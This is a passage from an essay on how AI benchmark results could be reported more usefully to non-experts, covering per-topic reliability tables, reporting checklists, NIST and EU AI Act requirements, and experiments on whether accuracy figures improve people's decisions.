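| Local rules | How soon must a landlord in this town return a deposit? | 500 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 200 |

A publisher that gave only the overall accuracy would report 71%. But 89% of the model's definite answers are right, as are 67% of its definite answers about local rules, which the tenant asks about most. Each addition to the table lets readers make another calculation.

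| What the publisher adds | What the reader can work out | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | Reliability when answering | 89% overall |
| Separate rows | Reliability for one kind of question, or for the reader's own mix | 67% for local rules, 78% for the tenant's mix |
| Unanswered questions | How often the model will be no help | 40% of questions about local rules |
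| Number of questions | Margin of error | About 5 points either way for local rules |
| Severe errors | Average loss from relying on an answer | $147 for local rules, $17 for statutes |
| Test conditions | Whether to adjust for search, effort or a newer version | Adjust if the tenant's app searches the web |
| Example questions | Whether the reader's question is of the same kind, and easier or harder | Depends on the question |

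As in the earlier example, 70% of the tenant's questions are about local rules. The average losses are based on $2,000 for a severe error and $50 for any other error. For local rules, the average loss per answer is (20 × $2,000 + 80 × $50) ÷ 300. A lawyer who catches 90% of errors would save the tenant about $132 per answer on local rules and $15 on statutes. If the lawyer charges $100 per answer, checking is worthwhile for local rules but not for statutes.

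The separate rows matter because, as Gans argues, an average misleads people whose questions fall where the model is weakest. The evaluator must already have most of the other figures to calculate a score. Only the severity column needs much new work, because an expert has to judge how bad each mistake is, but the expert would need to read only the 135 wrong answers out of 1,500.

### Reporting standards

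The idea of publishing results in separate rows goes back at least to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document published with a model that breaks its results down by group. For example, a card for a program that analyses faces would give separate error rates for women and men. The system cards that laboratories now publish descend from this proposal.

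STREAM, a checklist from 2025, sets out what to report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Much of it would suit any test: the number of questions, an example question, how the grading works, the exact model version, the uncertainty in the score, and how well human experts do.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the checklist with the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, which is what a layperson could use most easily. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but outsiders could not tell whether it tested factual recall or planning.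 A score of 70% on 33 questions would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

The reports often left out different information. Google's was the only one of the three to give confidence intervals for a virology test, but it omitted the human scores that the other two included. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources to Google's results, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The original chart showed only that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models.

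Test conditions made as much difference. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. The harder format, in which they had to identify every correct answer, showed an improvement from 35% for o1 to 44% for o3.

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so other companies' reports were probably worse. The comparison is old, and they had helped write the checklist they applied, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections.

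A much wider survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), found that published results usually omit settings needed to repeat the test. It covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and at least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. The researchers could compare different organisations' results on the same measure in 181 cases. In 94 of these, the results differed by more than their 5% threshold, though that threshold makes no allowance for chance.

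The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, or three fields out of 28. This probably understates what publishers report. Only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching record describing how the test works, so for most benchmarks many fields would have been empty even if the original paper contained the information.

Their tool has a summary view for readers without technical training. It replaces a list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also states what each test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. Policy specialists the researchers interviewed liked having this in one place, but the researchers have not yet tested whether it leads people to better conclusions.

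Government guidance so far addresses the people who run tests. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes its practices as voluntary and its main audience as technical staff. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators document what they want to measure, note whether a benchmark measures it directly or only as a proxy, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. An evaluator who followed this advice would supply several of the columns in the tenant's table.

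The gap is in explaining what the results mean for someone else. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published a best-practice document in July that explicitly excludes the interpretation of results.

### Testing by outsiders

Even with better documentation, developers would still choose and run their own tests. The AI researcher Nick McGreivy, cited in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025), compares this to letting drug companies decide whether their own drugs should go on sale. Advocates of standardised third-party testing want a system somewhat like crash tests for cars. Developers would submit each model before release to an independent organisation, which would run the same tests in the same way on every model and publish the results at launch.

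Better reporting would help more by making accurate scores comparable than by catching false ones. When Epoch AI reran a science test, it found that developers' own figures were accurate to within about a percentage point. But OpenAI has reported results for 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Anthropic has reported results for all 500. A model that solved 80% of the 477 tasks but none of the other 23 could accurately be reported as scoring 80% on the smaller set or 76% on the full one.

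An outside tester could also cover fields that developers neglect, though that depends on who pays and what they ask for. NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on questions they cannot have seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with models that interpret images as well as text, so it will not give the tenant a score in housing law at first.

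### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act requires accuracy figures to be published for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use". *Article 13* also requires the instructions to give the accuracy that users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must give the system's performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

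The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market (the provider), and the instructions are for the organisation that uses it (the deployer). An employer that buys software to sort job applications would receive the figures, but the applicants might never see them. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas covered, along with AI in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot that a tenant asks about a deposit would not normally fall into any of these categories.

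The duty does not apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

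How useful the figures will be depends on which metrics providers treat as relevant. If 50 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, a program that calls every mole harmless is 95% accurate. A hospital would need to know how many melanomas the program missed and how many false alarms it raised, but neither article lists these metrics. According to *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should present the information clearly and without misleading statements, but a recital is not itself binding.

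### Whether people decide better when they see the figures

Everything so far assumes that readers would use better figures if they had them. Experiments give mixed support for this. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. Readers outside their field cannot observe a model's accuracy, so a published figure might influence them more.

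But more appropriate trust doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy showed people a model's confidence in each of its predictions (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020). The participants' trust matched the model's reliability better, but this alone was not enough to improve the decisions they made with its help. They would also have needed knowledge the model lacked, so they could catch its mistakes.

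Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states a 95% chance of being right for 60 of them and a 60% chance for the other 40. If those figures are accurate, 57 answers in the first group and 24 in the second are right, for a total of 81. The reader still can't pick out the 3 wrong answers in the first group or the 16 in the second. The figures only let the reader treat the two groups differently, and whether that is worth doing depends on the stakes.

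| Loss from a wrong answer | Answer must be at least | Best policy without labels | Best policy with labels | Gain from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain from a right one | 50% likely | Accept all 100 | Accept all 100 | None |
| 4 times the gain | 80% likely | Accept all 100, worth 5 | Accept the first 60, worth 45 | 40 |
| 30 times the gain | 97% likely | Accept none | Accept none | None |

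The labels are very valuable in the middle row and worthless in the other two. A table by field is also useful only in some cases. If it shows that a model is right 94% of the time on statutes and 67% on local rules, it helps a tenant whose threshold for accepting an answer lies between those figures, but not one who would accept both answers or neither.

People may also fail to act on what they see. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 employees of a technology company biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the individual facts were wrong. Each participant read four biographies and judged whether a statement related to each was correct, with a link to Wikipedia for checking. One group saw the plain text. The others saw it with the false parts highlighted, the true parts highlighted, the false parts removed, or the false parts made vaguer. For example, "moving to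 Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| What participants saw | Correct judgments | Opened the link | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Highlighting the errors did not help, even though human annotators had identified them beforehand. The 12-point drop compared with plain text and the drop in use of the link could both be due to chance, because each group had only about 30 people. But if the drop in link use is real, the highlights may have led people to skip a check that would have helped them more.

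Removing the errors or making them vague worked significantly better than highlighting them. Participants in those groups read a more accurate text, so their results don't show that they had become better at judging it. The method also depends on knowing which parts are false. An automatic detector would remove some true statements and miss some false ones, and readers who trusted the system more would be more exposed to the remaining errors.

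Some earlier experiments were more encouraging. In one by Kim and others, cited by Do and Geyer, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance and made people's judgments more accurate. But participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz hardly ever declined to answer once they had a model's advice, even when wrong answers cost them money.

On this evidence, putting a percentage beside each answer would probably not help most readers much. Scores by field seem more useful earlier, when someone is choosing a model or deciding which questions to take to a professional. They could also help app developers. A developer who knew that a model got a third of its answers on local rules wrong could make the app search for the town's ordinance first, or decline the question, and a tenant using the app would benefit without seeing the scores.

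### Objections to publishing more

A published number tends to become a target. According to CJR, a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, found that OpenAI, Meta and Google tested many versions of their models privately and released only the best scores. This can raise a published score without improving the model. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score independently with a standard error of two points, the highest score will average about three points above the versions' true level.

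But developers already compete on published numbers, so the choice is between better and worse targets. CJR also describes a paper by OpenAI researchers, which argues that common tests encourage overconfidence by rewarding guesses. If a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly, guessing raises its accuracy from 60% to 70% but adds 30 wrong answers. A table with a column for wrong answers would show that increase, and a column for unanswered questions would show whether a model declines to answer too often. Keeping the questions private and requiring developers to report every version they test would address much of the remaining problem.

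A stronger objection is that a table with 42 topics gives false precision, because most of the differences between its rows may be noise. To measure a reliability of 70% to within 5 points either way, an evaluator needs about 320 definite answers per topic, or more than 13,000 for 42 topics. The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions, and the current version has 3,000. Publishers could print a range beside each figure and merge topics until the ranges are narrow enough to be useful. For the tenant, three rows based on 500 questions each would be better than thirty rows based on 50 each.

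To be useful to a reader, the range should also allow for both the choice of questions and variation between runs. In a February 2026 statistical report, NIST analysed results for 22 models on three benchmarks and recommended methods that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current ones. According to Executive Gov, the report distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from other measures of performance.

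All this costs money, especially when experts have to write thousands of questions. That justifies patience with new tests, but not with missing details about existing ones. Reed and colleagues point out that companies could fill some gaps by copying facts from a benchmark's original paper, such as the number of questions. Many organisations, particularly in industry, have told NIST that standard formats would reduce the work of writing and reading AI documentation.

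Models change faster than anyone can test them, so any table of scores will soon be out of date. Publishers should put the model version and date on each table, because a newer model isn't always better. CJR reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found GPT-5 significantly worse than the older o4-mini-high at working out where a photograph was taken. An old table is still somewhat useful. If local rules were much harder than statutes for last year's model, they are probably still harder for this year's, and readers can use that gap to adjust a newer overall score.

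### Tests that professions build themselves

People who deal with the consequences of mistakes are best placed to fill in the severity column. Doctors and lawyers have started building tests for their own fields, and CJR argues that journalists should do the same, because AI companies' benchmarks rarely measure what matters in a newsroom.

In the summer of 2025, a project at Northwestern University brought 23 journalists together to work out what a news benchmark would contain. They settled on six uses: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarising, adapting content to another format, background research and fact-checking. They also found it hard to turn these into a general test, because a good summary for a financial newswire may be a poor one for a local paper, and the most realistic test documents are often confidential.

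CJR therefore suggests that each newsroom also write "fail tests" for the tasks it cares about most. A general score isn't enough, because a model can improve overall and still get worse at one task. OpenAI promoted GPT-5's better visual reasoning, and CJR found it slightly better at establishing when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. Bellingcat, which tested only whether the model could identify the place, found that it had got worse. An editor who relied on the general claim could have switched to a weaker tool for locating photographs.

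A small fail test is better at ruling a model out than at approving it. If a model misplaces 10 of 30 photographs, the editor has enough reason not to use it. If it places all 30 correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 10%, by the rule of three. Newsrooms could narrow that range by pooling their tests, and CJR recommends sharing the work because good evaluation takes many resources. NIST has also drafted a framework for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all evaluation.

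A test built for professionals may not suit the people they serve. A test of contract review, which is mostly what lawyers want, may not show whether a model can tell tenants when they will get their deposit back. A tenants' advice centre could build a more useful test from questions people have brought in, without filling in missing facts or tidying the wording. Lawyers would still have to write the answer key and grade the mistakes. Because they could lose clients to a model that answers housing questions well, the centre should publish enough example questions and graded answers for other lawyers to check.
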